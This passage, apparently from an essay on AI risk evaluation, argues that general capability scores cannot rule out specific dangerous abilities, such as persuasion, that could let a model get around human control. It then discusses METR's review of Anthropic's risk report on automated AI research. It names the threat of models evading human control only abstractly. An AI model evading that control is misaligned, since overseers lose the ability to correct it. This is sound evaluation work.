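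A low general score also can't rule out a dangerous ability that doesn't need much general capability. Researchers have made a small language model persuasive, for example. To rule out danger, a metric has to cover every ability that could by itself let a model get around human control, or at least one ability that every way of doing so requires. Nobody has shown that pretraining loss, training compute or a capability index meets that standard. Tests of specific abilities come closer, if the list of abilities is complete and the tests bring out the models' best performance.

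Reassurance of this kind also becomes outdated as models improve. In November, with much more access to private data than before, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's report, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Since then, the top score among the company's internal models on its capability index has risen from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, a gain about as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
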